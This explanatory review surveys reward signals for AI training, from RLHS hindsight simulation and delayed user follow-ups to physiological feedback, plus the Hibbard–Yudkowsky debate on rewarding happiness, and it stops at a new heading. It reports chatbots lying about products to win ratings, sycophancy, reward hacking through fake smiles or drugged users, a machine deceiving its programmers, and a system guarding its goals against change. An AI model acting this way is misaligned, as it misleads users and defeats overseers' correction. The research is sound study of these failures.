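A person who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences the guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that RLHF therefore rewards a system for raising people's expectations, whether or not it improves their outcomes. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, postpones the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution.

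1. The chatbot sees the price and eight features of three products. The shopper can't see the features and has to ask about them.
2. The shopper talks to the chatbot, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what will happen, simulates the result, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The shopper, now knowing the result, compares two such conversations and picks the better service.
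5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the shopper and the world model. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons this way, and trained other chatbots on comparisons made without step 3. They then scored shoppers 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. A shopper who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough scored 0.8.

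The table gives the results for a small chatbot based on Llama 2. Ratings and outcomes both range from −1 to 1.

| When the shopper judged | Satisfaction rating | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, much smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the shoppers bought something unsuitable. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate judgements told a shopper that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The one trained with hindsight said that none of the three had it. In experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice, ratings also rose and outcomes worsened under immediate feedback.

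The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people. Each participant received a requirement for a product, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and could return it, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
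| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The experiment is strong evidence that hindsight can remove a reward for lying about products, but weaker evidence about wellbeing, because the researchers assigned the requirements and a single fact decided whether a purchase was good. On a separate benchmark of other behaviour, hindsight training raised average accuracy on tests of invented information from 0.44 to 0.50, but barely changed a sycophancy score on which lower is better (0.685 before and 0.667 after).

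### If the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much of the future an evaluator needs to see. They treat the user's benefit as a sum of rewards over future steps, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before (γ is between 0 and 1). An evaluator who sees only the first N steps can misjudge the difference between two conversations by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

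where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at a step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when N = 0, 3.1 when N = 10 and 0.4 when N = 30. An evaluator whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model therefore chooses more and more like one who has seen everything.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees what would really happen. For simulated outcomes, Liang and colleagues instead argue that the developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's input. A false claim about a television may then raise the shopper's hopes, but it can't change the simulated result, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

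This protects the reward from persuasion but not from every mistake in the simulation. Suppose that, among the users who want to quit their jobs, 40% of those who are encouraged end up glad of the advice, compared with 60% of those who are warned. A simulator that gets one outcome in five wrong at random would put these figures at 44% and 56%, so the warning would still score higher. But a simulator that overestimates how well new businesses do might put them at 65% and 60%, and training would then favour encouragement. The chatbot would have learned to recommend whatever the simulator overrates, even though it never influenced the simulator.

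The outcome fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 in the test with the smaller world model, which is reassuring on this point. But a shopping simulator only has to compare a requirement with a short list of features, and no such list exists for a marriage or a career. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough for situations that unfold in several stages.

### Asking the same people later

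Developers can avoid the simulator by following up with real users. Anderson and colleagues propose waiting days or weeks after a conversation, then asking users who opted in about their regrets and progress. Developers would at first use the answers to evaluate systems, and would train on them only once researchers had validated the measures.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that collects such answers. When someone finishes a conversation with a chatbot on one of nine topics, such as travel or job applications, the extension prompts them for a rating. It then checks their Gmail for a message on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. After a hotel confirmation arrives, for example, it might show the travel advice again and request a new rating.

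Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants gave both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 of the 71 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after checking the advice against research papers.

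Average ratings worsened on all five qualities, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). If the five tests were independent, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one such result by luck. Most of the conversations were about homework, and an email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. The repeated surveys may also have affected the ratings. One participant said the surveys had made them more aware of how affirming the chatbot was. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so the experiment shows that later judgements can differ but doesn't test whether training on them improves a system.

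### Which reply deserves the blame

Even an accurate follow-up gives the developer only one answer about many replies. The developer still has to work out how much each reply contributed to the later result, which reinforcement learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking a chatbot about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and each time the chatbot replies that the other person is probably just busy. No single reply is very bad, but weeks of them can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, and the user later says, "I wish I'd seen it sooner".

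If the developer gives every reply the same low reward, training will discourage the useful ones too. One solution is a value model, which predicts how a conversation will end from what has been said so far. The developer can then reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose a good ending is worth 1 and regret 0, and the value model first predicts 0.60.

| Event | Prediction afterwards | Reward |
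|---|---|---|
| The chatbot reassures the user | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| It reassures the user again | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| It asks what the user would tell a friend in the same position | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| It goes back to reassurance | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| The user reports regret | 0 (actual outcome) | −0.20 |

The question now earns a positive reward although the conversation ended badly. The rewards add up to −0.60, which is the actual outcome minus the starting prediction. This technique, called potential-based shaping, subtracts the same amount from every conversation that begins in the same place, so the best strategy stays the same even if the intermediate predictions are wrong. Anderson and colleagues recommend it for that reason, but add that it doesn't help a developer decide what counts as a good ending.

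The guarantee depends on the last row. If a developer skips the follow-up and treats the value model's final prediction as the outcome, the developer is optimizing a proxy again, and the system may learn to produce conversations that merely resemble those that ended well.

Anderson and colleagues also describe two signals, one easier to collect and one harder. The easier one consists of markers, based on psychological research, that a grader can score in a single reply. A reply might earn credit for helping the user tolerate uncertainty, inviting them to consider another person's perspective, or offering support without endorsing their account of events. No one has to wait for an outcome, but researchers first have to show that the markers predict outcomes that matter. A system could also learn to add a token question about the other person's feelings to the same flattering reply. A similar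 added phrase sometimes swayed the grader in *Who's in Charge?*.

A developer can compare whole conversations and reward the one that led to less regret or greater clarity. The developer then doesn't have to work out how much each reply contributed to the outcome, but this signal is hard to collect because it needs a later report on every conversation used.

### How recommender systems came to reward retention

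Companies that recommend videos, posts and products first optimized their systems for clicks, views and likes. As Denton and colleagues recount, the companies later recognized that these signals often diverged from users' longer-term interests and began to optimize for "long-term value". In practice they mostly measured this by retention, or whether users kept coming back. Optimizing for retention can leave problems such as addiction untouched or make them worse.

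Work at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, is an example. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) sets an ideal reward of 1 if a user returns and is active within a certain time after a recommendation, and 0 if not. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) says this goal is appealing because sustained engagement usually brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions. It reports improved retention in an online experiment with 24 million users. But *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may also return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. Measuring use over a longer period therefore doesn't bring a reward closer to wellbeing.

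*GenRec* (2026), which describes a recommendation model at Netflix, lists maximizing members' long-term satisfaction, rather than short-term engagement alone, as a goal. That goal sounds closer to wellbeing, but the documented training signal is still behaviour on the platform. Because real long-term measures are noisy and arrive late, Netflix uses reward models to estimate how strongly an immediate event, such as watching a title, correlates with long-term outcomes, and gives events with higher estimates more weight in training. This may well improve on counting clicks.

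The same distinction applies to companies that make chatbots. The training signals described earlier, OpenAI's thumbs ratings and Anthropic's grading against written principles, don't measure how users fared afterwards, so a general commitment to users' wellbeing from either company wouldn't show that it trains on wellbeing. Denton and colleagues work at Google, but their paper is an argument about the field and doesn't describe how Google trains its models. Anderson and colleagues want any provider that markets a "wellbeing mode" to disclose what the mode optimizes and how the provider evaluates it, and to repeat the same tests after major updates.

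Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose a recommender that would sometimes recommend nothing. They define the benefit of an outing as its enjoyment minus the burden of getting there. One of their rules allows a suggestion only if its benefit is likely enough to be zero or more. The other allows a suggestion only if it is expected to be nearly as good as the user's best option. Suppose a restaurant across town offers 8 units of enjoyment with a travel burden of 6, and a nearby café offers 5 with a burden of 1. A system that ranks by enjoyment recommends the restaurant. The restaurant passes the first rule, with a benefit of 2, but may fail the second, because the café's benefit is 4.

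A platform using these rules would have to estimate what its users would have done without it. Uğurel and Yabe point out that nobody can observe this in real life, and they test the rules on simulated travellers. A chatbot developer would have the same difficulty working out whether an evening spent talking to the chatbot was better for a user than a call to a friend.

### Smiles, pulses and brain signals

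All the signals described so far come from what people say or do on purpose. Some researchers have tried to learn from involuntary reactions, which have the advantage of not being influenced by politeness, as survey answers can be.

*Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment that used facial expressions to improve a program that draws simple sketches. Seven people first rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. Ratings were higher when people looked contented or amused (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55) and lower when they looked sad or were frowning in concentration (−0.41 and −0.58). The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches, trained a model to predict the reactions, and adjusted the drawing program to produce sketches with better predicted reactions.

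New viewers, who didn't know which version had drawn which sketch, preferred the adjusted program 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times. They also looked significantly more amused and less sad. The program had apparently learned to draw cats with large, smiling faces because people smile more at them. This is harmless in a drawing program, but people have long disagreed about what a superintelligent system would do with such a reward.

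The expressions were noisy evidence. People smiled at the idea of an AI system drawing, or at their own faces on the screen, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. Jaques and colleagues cite research showing that people often smile when frustrated. Viewers also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen, so the same expression could mean different things early and late in a session.

More recent work uses facial cues to adjust a system's replies during a conversation. *Aura* (2026) reports that a language model that adapted to these cues achieved greater learning gains than GPT-4o and Llama 3, in less time. It also warns that facial expressions vary between cultures and may not reliably reveal what people feel or think. Some users found it "weird" when the system responded to something they hadn't said. Jaques and colleagues suggested that a home assistant might treat an angry or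 frustrated tone of voice as negative feedback, but they didn't test this.

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) trained a reward function on people's pulse measurements, which change as the body prepares for danger, such as when driving fast around a bend. They gave this reward function to a system learning to drive in a simulator, and the system learned faster and had fewer collisions during training. The pulse works well here because what alarms a person while driving is usually dangerous. In a conversation, a raised pulse could come from fear, excitement or a well-deserved challenge.

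Most research on brain signals concerns robots and games. Electrodes on the scalp can detect an error-related potential, a brief electrical response when somebody sees a mistake. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this response is appealing as a reward because it is automatic, so a person can give feedback without stopping to press a button. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) used decoders fitted to 12 people's recordings. With nearly every person's decoder, the system learned faster than from an occasional reward alone, even when the decoder was moderately accurate. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, reports that a simulated robot arm trained with such signals moved objects around obstacles about as well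 as one trained on a detailed hand-written reward.

Changes in blood flow at the front of the brain are another possible source of rewards. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded these changes in 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm and two video games. They trained models to tell from the recordings how well the robot or game character was doing. The models scored 67% on a standard accuracy measure when distinguishing good performance from poor, and 46% when distinguishing three levels. A small sample of a new person's data improved the results considerably. The signal lags behind events by five to seven seconds, and the researchers haven't yet used it to train a system.

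The closest work on chatbots uses readers' gaze and mouse movements. According to figures cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), only 1–3% of users press a thumbs button. The researchers tracked the gaze and mouse movements of 59 online workers as they read chatbot replies. A reward model that used only the text predicted which of two replies a reader preferred 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding gaze and mouse data raised accuracy to 64%. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, partly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through a long reply. When the researchers trained eight language models using the predictions based on gaze and mouse data, quality improved nearly three times as much as with the text-based reward model.

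None of these experiments measured wellbeing. Chang and colleagues predicted preferences, Santaniello and colleagues predicted performance in a task, and Jaques and colleagues chose to reward the expressions that accompanied high ratings. A reward calibrated on approval has the same errors as approval. For example, a user who enjoys flattery will probably smile at it as well as press thumbs-up. At best, a physical signal shows how somebody feels at that moment, which can be a poor guide to their wellbeing, as with the athlete in training.

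### Surveillance and persuasion

Rewards based on later outcomes or bodily signals require far more personal data than a thumbs button collects. Developers might have to track people's purchases, relationships and health, or keep a camera on their faces. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *Sensed but Not Told* how a system could misuse such data. They gave 24 people virtual-reality headsets with built-in sensors and had a chatbot argue against the participants' opinions. In half the conversations, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone.

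In the first two conversations, before participants knew about the data, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across all four, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but the effect on opinions did not clearly weaken. Disclosure always came halfway through, so fatigue or practice may explain part of the change. The chatbot received extra instructions along with the data, so the data may not account for the whole effect. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that telling people about sensors is enough to protect them.

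Anderson and colleagues accept that measuring outcomes can invade privacy, but say developers should collect as little data as possible, from people who opt in. The browser extension described above, for example, stores browsing records on the user's own computer and asks for permission to share only the period between a conversation and the related email. Evaluation also needs much less data than training. A few hundred volunteers can help a developer compare two versions of a system, whereas a reward needs information about a very large number of conversations. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and the people who are doing worst may be the least likely to answer.

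Because outcomes are noisy, even an evaluation needs many people. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found an effect of 0.20 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small at the usual 5% threshold, a developer needs about 390 people per version. An effect a quarter as large takes 16 times as many, or about 6,300. Anderson and colleagues reply that the usual alternatives, such as engagement and retention, also affect people's lives, and that nobody checks how. This is a good argument for measuring outcomes, but a noisy measure may still be a poor reward.

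### Paternalism and disputed values

A system rewarded for wellbeing may override what users want. Someone who asks for a resignation letter could get a lecture about savings instead, because earlier users regretted resigning. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between a concierge mode that carries out requests, a collaborator mode that thinks a problem through with them, and a coach mode that challenges them. The system would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults and labels also steer people.

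The objection is stronger for markers chosen by psychologists or a target heart rate, which may reflect standards that a user rejects, than for follow-up questions, which let users judge by their own standards. But training on follow-up answers can still impose the majority's judgement on everyone else, such as the users in the job example who preferred encouragement even in hindsight. Being able to overrule the system matters most to people like them.

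People also disagree about what wellbeing is. Denton and colleagues point out that standards differ between cultures, and that developers would have to specify whose welfare they are optimizing, over what period and according to which values. An approval reward also involves these choices, since it counts only the rater at the moment of rating and leaves out the friend who never receives an apology. A reward based on the user's own later satisfaction may leave them out too.

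### Preference as the default

Some people think training on immediate preference is the right default because it produces systems that most people find useful and pleasant, while a system that pursues their long-term good could seem intrusive and drive them away. Anderson and colleagues largely agree where users can judge the result at once, as with summaries or code. For personal guidance, they propose only that providers offer at least one optional mode optimized for longer-term outcomes.

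Others would leave training alone and improve the product with better instructions and settings, which developers can change quickly. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained to please will keep working against such instructions. In the *FIGS* experiments, however, a carefully worded instruction greatly reduced sycophancy without removing much deserved validation. Those experiments tested single models under fixed conditions, so they don't show that the effect would last through months of conversation.

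An optional mode also helps only if people want to use it. Most participants in the short comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. The people who would benefit most from a coach may leave it switched off.

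## The Hibbard–Yudkowsky dispute over rewarding happiness

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed rewarding machines far more intelligent than people for making people happy. The machines would judge happiness from faces, voices and body language, much as the drawing program in the previous section learned from viewers' smiles. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, argued that such a machine would destroy the world. While the two debated this on public mailing lists between 2002 and 2006, Hibbard changed the design to use both kinds of signal, with happiness as the reward and people's agreement as the test of what happiness is.

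### Hibbard's two designs

Hibbard (2001) argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* that rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, are always ambiguous, and that a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes in them as a lawyer would. He preferred to shape the machine's goals instead. Developers would train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's expressions, then build the recognizer permanently into a more powerful machine. That machine would receive a positive reward when people were happy and a negative one when they were unhappy. It would also learn to predict future happiness, and Hibbard suggested rewarding it for people's health and wealth too.

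In an email, Hibbard (2003) turned this into a draft regulation. It would require any learning machine above a certain computing power, perhaps 10^15 operations per second, to start with human happiness as its only source of reward.

A permanent recognizer can't adapt if technology changes what people are like. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), Hibbard therefore replaced it with two processes that keep learning.

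- A recognition process learns to identify humans and their happiness. Its reward is agreement from "the currently recognized set of humans".
- A behaviour process learns how to act in the world. Its reward is human happiness, as the recognition process defines it.

Hibbard also wanted the machine to give heavy weight to the long term, so that it wouldn't cause later misery for the sake of immediate pleasure. Suppose a drug gives someone 10 units of happiness now but reduces their happiness by 1 unit in every later year. If each year counts γ times as much as the one before, the drug's total value is 10 − γ/(1 − γ). That is +1 when γ is 0.9 but −9 when γ is 0.95, so a machine that gives enough weight to the future wouldn't supply the drug.

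A machine that maximizes average happiness can raise the average by letting unhappy people die. If nine people have a happiness of +5 and one has −5, the average is 4. It rises to 5 if the unhappy person dies and is no longer counted. Hibbard proposed continuing to count the dead, at the lowest possible happiness value. If that value is −10, the death lowers the average to 3.5.

This removes the incentive to kill, but it also rewards the machine for keeping alive someone at −9 who wants to die. It also fits badly with Hibbard's proposal, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), that machines should put the least happy people first. If that proposal were taken literally, the dead would always be the least happy, and nothing could help them. Hibbard recognized that inconsolably unhappy people might absorb all of the machines' effort, and he thought a political process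 would have to settle such questions.

### The argument from classification

Yudkowsky (2008) used Hibbard's 2001 design as an example of technical failure in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he asked whether the machine would fill the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of smiley faces. His reasoning, set out in *Magical Categories* (2008), has three premises.

1. Training examples are compatible with many different ways of sorting cases that aren't among them.
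2. A powerful system will reach, or create, cases unlike any of the examples.
3. Intelligence lets a system tell these cases apart, but doesn't make it sort them as people would.

A machine rewarded for smiles might classify something very unlike a smiling person as a smile, and then make as many of those things as it could.

The premise about examples rests partly on counting. If objects have three yes/no features, there are 8 possible objects and 2^8, or 256, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. After a trainer labels five of the objects, the other three can still be sorted in 2^3, or 8, ways. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and labels can cover only a tiny fraction of them. How a system classifies the rest depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others.

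Yudkowsky illustrates this with a well-known story that he couldn't trace to a source and that may not be true. Researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It sorted another 100 photos perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

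The second premise explains why tests might not reveal the problem. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Nobody corrects the way it sorts molecular smiley faces, because it can't make any yet. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in an email to Hibbard that once it can, a vast number of tiny smiles will far outweigh its makers' frowns. A commenter on *Magical Categories* added that a machine which understood its situation would behave well mainly to trick its programmers until it no longer needed them, rather than for the few smiles it could earn.

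The third premise depends on the difference between telling two things apart and classifying them. A program can check whether two photos are identical by comparing their pixels. Whether a photo shows a smile also depends on what the category will be used for. Someone classifying artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone designing a reward for a powerful machine wouldn't want a painted smile to count.

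These premises show only that a machine could sort new cases wrongly. Children also learn categories from limited examples, and they mostly end up agreeing with other people about new cases. Yudkowsky therefore also needs to show that a machine's inductive bias is unlikely to match ours where it matters. He argues that people rely on many values they don't notice when they decide what a concept covers. For example, a machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage.

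But the mistakes don't have to be common. In the earlier example of best-of-n selection, a bad output that appeared only 2% of the time was usually selected once the system could choose from 100 outputs. A machine that searches far more widely needs only one case that is easy to produce and that it wrongly counts as a smile.

### Drugged people and tiny speakers

In 2003 Yudkowsky also objected that "euphoride", an imaginary drug that produces happiness, would satisfy Hibbard's reward. A drugged person is a real human who smiles and may feel pleasure, so the machine hasn't misclassified anything, as it had with the smiley faces. It also makes no such mistake in a scenario from *Magical Categories*, where it has a perfect concept of a human smile, wires people's faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies.

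Better recognition wouldn't prevent either outcome, because the problem is the choice of goal. Whether permanent drugged bliss is bad for the person also depends on the theory of wellbeing, as it does for life in the experience machine.

Yudkowsky saw "no relevant difference" between the original design and the 2004 one, which was meant to be safer. A machine that learns what happiness is from people's agreement also has to learn what agreement is. In a later email, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined molecule-sized speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!". If the machine counted these as people agreeing with its definition of happiness, it could adopt whatever definition was easiest to satisfy. In the *Magical Categories* version, the machine mass-produces things that, by its own standards, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, because hydrogen atoms are easy to make.

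The argument from classification applies to any reward that a system has to recognize from examples, so it is not a reason to prefer expressed agreement to underlying states as a reward.

### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard's best-known reply is that the smiley-face scenario contradicts itself. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) wrote that Yudkowsky assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Hibbard (2006) argued in an email that by the time people can build a superintelligence, they will be able to build recognition more accurate than their own. He also complained that the tank story was about a simple neural network, when he had never claimed that simple networks were enough. Reinforcement learning is a framework that covers many algorithms, including ones nobody has invented yet.

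Yudkowsky agreed that the machine could tell the two apart, so the charge of contradiction fails if taken literally. A better version of the charge is that, to control a galaxy with people in it, a machine would have to predict what people do and say, including what they would call a smile in strange cases. It would then know how people classify such cases, as well as how the cases differ. Yudkowsky has to maintain that the machine would know this and still be rewarded according to a different standard.

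Hibbard (2006), in his fullest reply, gave a reason to expect the two to match. He argued that people depend on agreeing with each other about what things are, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to agree with them too if its recognition process is rewarded for doing so. Some borderline cases will remain in dispute, but nobody thinks a molecular smiley face is a human. This answers the third premise, because a reward for matching human categories could lead a machine to adopt them even though intelligence alone may not. Hibbard also accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that he should speak of classifying "in the same way humans do" instead of recognizing as accurately as they do. The tiny speakers are an objection to this answer, since the machine must already know whose agreement counts.

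Hibbard (2003) replied to the objection about drugs that an intelligent machine would have a detailed model of what causes happiness. It would connect long-term happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and addiction. He argued that a baby's love for its mother begins with touch, warmth and milk but grows much richer as the baby learns about her. He also said that he responded to the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, a simple signal, yet it had never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

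This reply is weak because a better model of the world helps a machine get its reward but doesn't change what the reward is for. If drugs cause misery because they wear off or damage people's health, the machine could look for one that does neither. Hibbard also cared about his wife in ways that had nothing to do with the sound of her voice. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, pressed the point in 2006 by suggesting that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) answered that most people wouldn't recognize this as long-term life satisfaction, which they associate with being active, having love in their lives and doing meaningful work. He added that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions.

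That deals with the pleasure centres, but it conflicts with Hibbard's position in 2005. He wanted each person to express their own wellbeing, because he thought this measure best respected their freedom. Somebody whose pleasure centres never switch off might well say they were satisfied, and the machine would now overrule them because other people have a different idea of a satisfying life. The reward now depends less on how a person feels and more on an objective list that most people endorse.

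Yudkowsky (2002) had raised a related problem, asking what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. Hibbard (2002) replied, "Getting what I want makes me happy." That is often true, but a parent can want their children to be safe after the parent's death, when their safety can no longer make the parent happy. Some later readers thought Yudkowsky had treated the proposal as cruder than it was. A commenter quoted in a LessWrong discussion of complex value systems wrote that Hibbard had complex goals in mind when he spoke of keeping people happy, but hadn't communicated this well.

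### Letting recognized humans decide who is human

In the 2004 design, the people the machine already recognizes as human help decide whom it will recognize next. Hibbard chose this because he expected people to change, perhaps by becoming superintelligent themselves, and wanted the machine's categories to change with them. This kind of circularity isn't always a fault, since clubs and countries also let existing members decide whom to admit.

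The procedure does make the outcome depend on every earlier step. Suppose the machine starts by recognizing 100 people as human, then mistakenly recognizes 150 loudspeakers that always say yes. The loudspeakers now make up 60% of the recognized humans. If the machine goes by majority agreement, it will conclude that the loudspeakers are human, and they can outvote the 100 people on what happiness is. Because agreement within the recognized group is the only test, the procedure doesn't reveal the mistake.

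Hibbard can reply that people all agree about speakers, so the machine would never make this mistake. That is plausible for speakers but less so for cases where people disagree. In 2001 he expected people to copy their minds into artificial brains. It is hard to say whether such a copy is human. If the machine decided that it was, a large number of copies could settle the next question by themselves.

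The behaviour process also has an incentive to influence the people whose agreement shapes the definition of happiness, because it receives more reward if the recognition process adopts a definition that is easier to satisfy. It may also have an incentive to stop the definition from changing. Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that a machine able to modify itself would judge every change by its current goals, and would therefore remove any part of itself that might later alter them. Hibbard answered that reinforcement learning is fundamental to how minds work rather than an optional part, and that the machine's values would drift only under human control. But that control requires the machine to keep learning from people even once it is able to stop.

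Hibbard later worked on such problems himself. His *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) deals with agents that alter their own observations to get a high score. His solution is to define the agent's goal in terms of its learned model of the world. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses a machine "corrupting the reward generator", where the generator is the people whose values determine the machine's reward. He proposes that the machine judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time.

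Suppose a machine can either leave future people as they are or alter them so that they love whatever happens. Unaltered people would rate their lives 8 out of 10, and altered people would rate theirs 10. If the machine goes by the ratings of the people living at the time, it should alter them. If it goes by the ratings of today's people, and they give the unaltered future 8 and the altered one 0, it should not.

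This answers the tiny-speakers objection better than the 2004 design did, because today's people would reject a galaxy full of speakers and the speakers' output would not count. The machine would still need to predict accurately what today's people would think of futures they have never imagined. Relying on today's people could also preserve their moral mistakes, so a designer would have to decide when to let later generations judge instead.

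### What modern models change

Modern language models learn from huge amounts of text how people use words such as "happy", "human" and "agree", and they can apply those words to unusual cases. A current model can easily recognize that a molecule-sized speaker isn't a person expressing an opinion. Several of the studies above relied on this ability when they used models to grade replies.

This counts in Hibbard's favour. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of categories such as "good", which no training data could fully convey. The models' success suggests that with enough data a machine's generalizations can come much closer to people's than the tank story implies, though it doesn't refute the counting argument. Matthew Barnett argued similarly in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4's ability to judge outcomes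 much as people do showed that specifying human values was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected.

Yudkowsky's side replies that a machine can understand what people value without wanting it. Rob Bensinger defended this view in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Ordinary RLHF can produce this gap between understanding and motivation. If raters favour responses that agree with them, a reward model fitted to their choices rewards flattery, however well the system being trained understands what flattery is.

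Both men also imagined a machine that tries to increase its reward for as long as it runs. Developers usually reward a language model only during training. The model that people then use may have kept the behavior that earned reward without trying to obtain more. This makes a sudden switch to manufacturing smiles less likely, but doesn't guarantee that the behavior is good.

Developers can use a model's understanding of human concepts to calculate the reward, which brings the reward closer to what the model understands. Anthropic did this when it had Claude grade replies about relationships. This method resembles Hibbard's plan but uses written principles instead of facial expressions.

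A grader that has learned a concept can still misapply it, as the one in *Who's in Charge?* did when an added phrase influenced its judgment. This error is far less dramatic than mistaking a speaker for a person, but a system trained against the grader can exploit it in the same way, and developers can correct it only if they notice it.

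## Assent produced by the system being judged

The tiny speakers in Yudkowsky's argument are an extreme case of a machine producing its own approval. A chatbot can also produce approval in real people, because it talks to the person who will rate it. *Manufactured assent* is agreement that the judged system produced by changing what a person believes, feels or wants in ways they wouldn't endorse if informed.

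An AI system can win approval for flawed work by hiding facts from the person judging it, changing the judge's beliefs about facts in plain view, or changing what the judge wants. Similarly, a builder who leaves a crack in a customer's wall can still get a good review by plastering over the crack, convincing the customer that it is harmless, or getting the customer to like old, cracked walls. The first two methods both leave the judge with a false belief, but they have different remedies. A judge who can see more will find a hidden fault but may still fall for a bad argument.

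### Honest persuasion and good teaching

Doctors and teachers also change people's minds. A doctor who shows a patient a scan and explains why an operation is necessary has produced the patient's agreement. That agreement isn't manufactured, because the patient would not object if they knew everything the doctor knew, including why the doctor chose those words. Teaching can change wants as well as beliefs. A pupil who finds the piano boring at ten may love it at fifteen and be glad the teacher persisted.

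A system can fail this test while saying only true things. A chatbot could tell a smoker that smoking relaxes many people and that some smokers live to 90, without mentioning the health risks. Both claims are true, but a smoker who learned what the chatbot had left out would feel misled. The definition also doesn't require intent. If training rewards replies that happen to mislead people, the system will produce more of them, whether or not it plans to.

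The definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a person would endorse if they were informed. The influence may also change the standards the person would use to judge it, so the answer can depend on whether one asks them before or after the influence.

### Hiding failures from the rater

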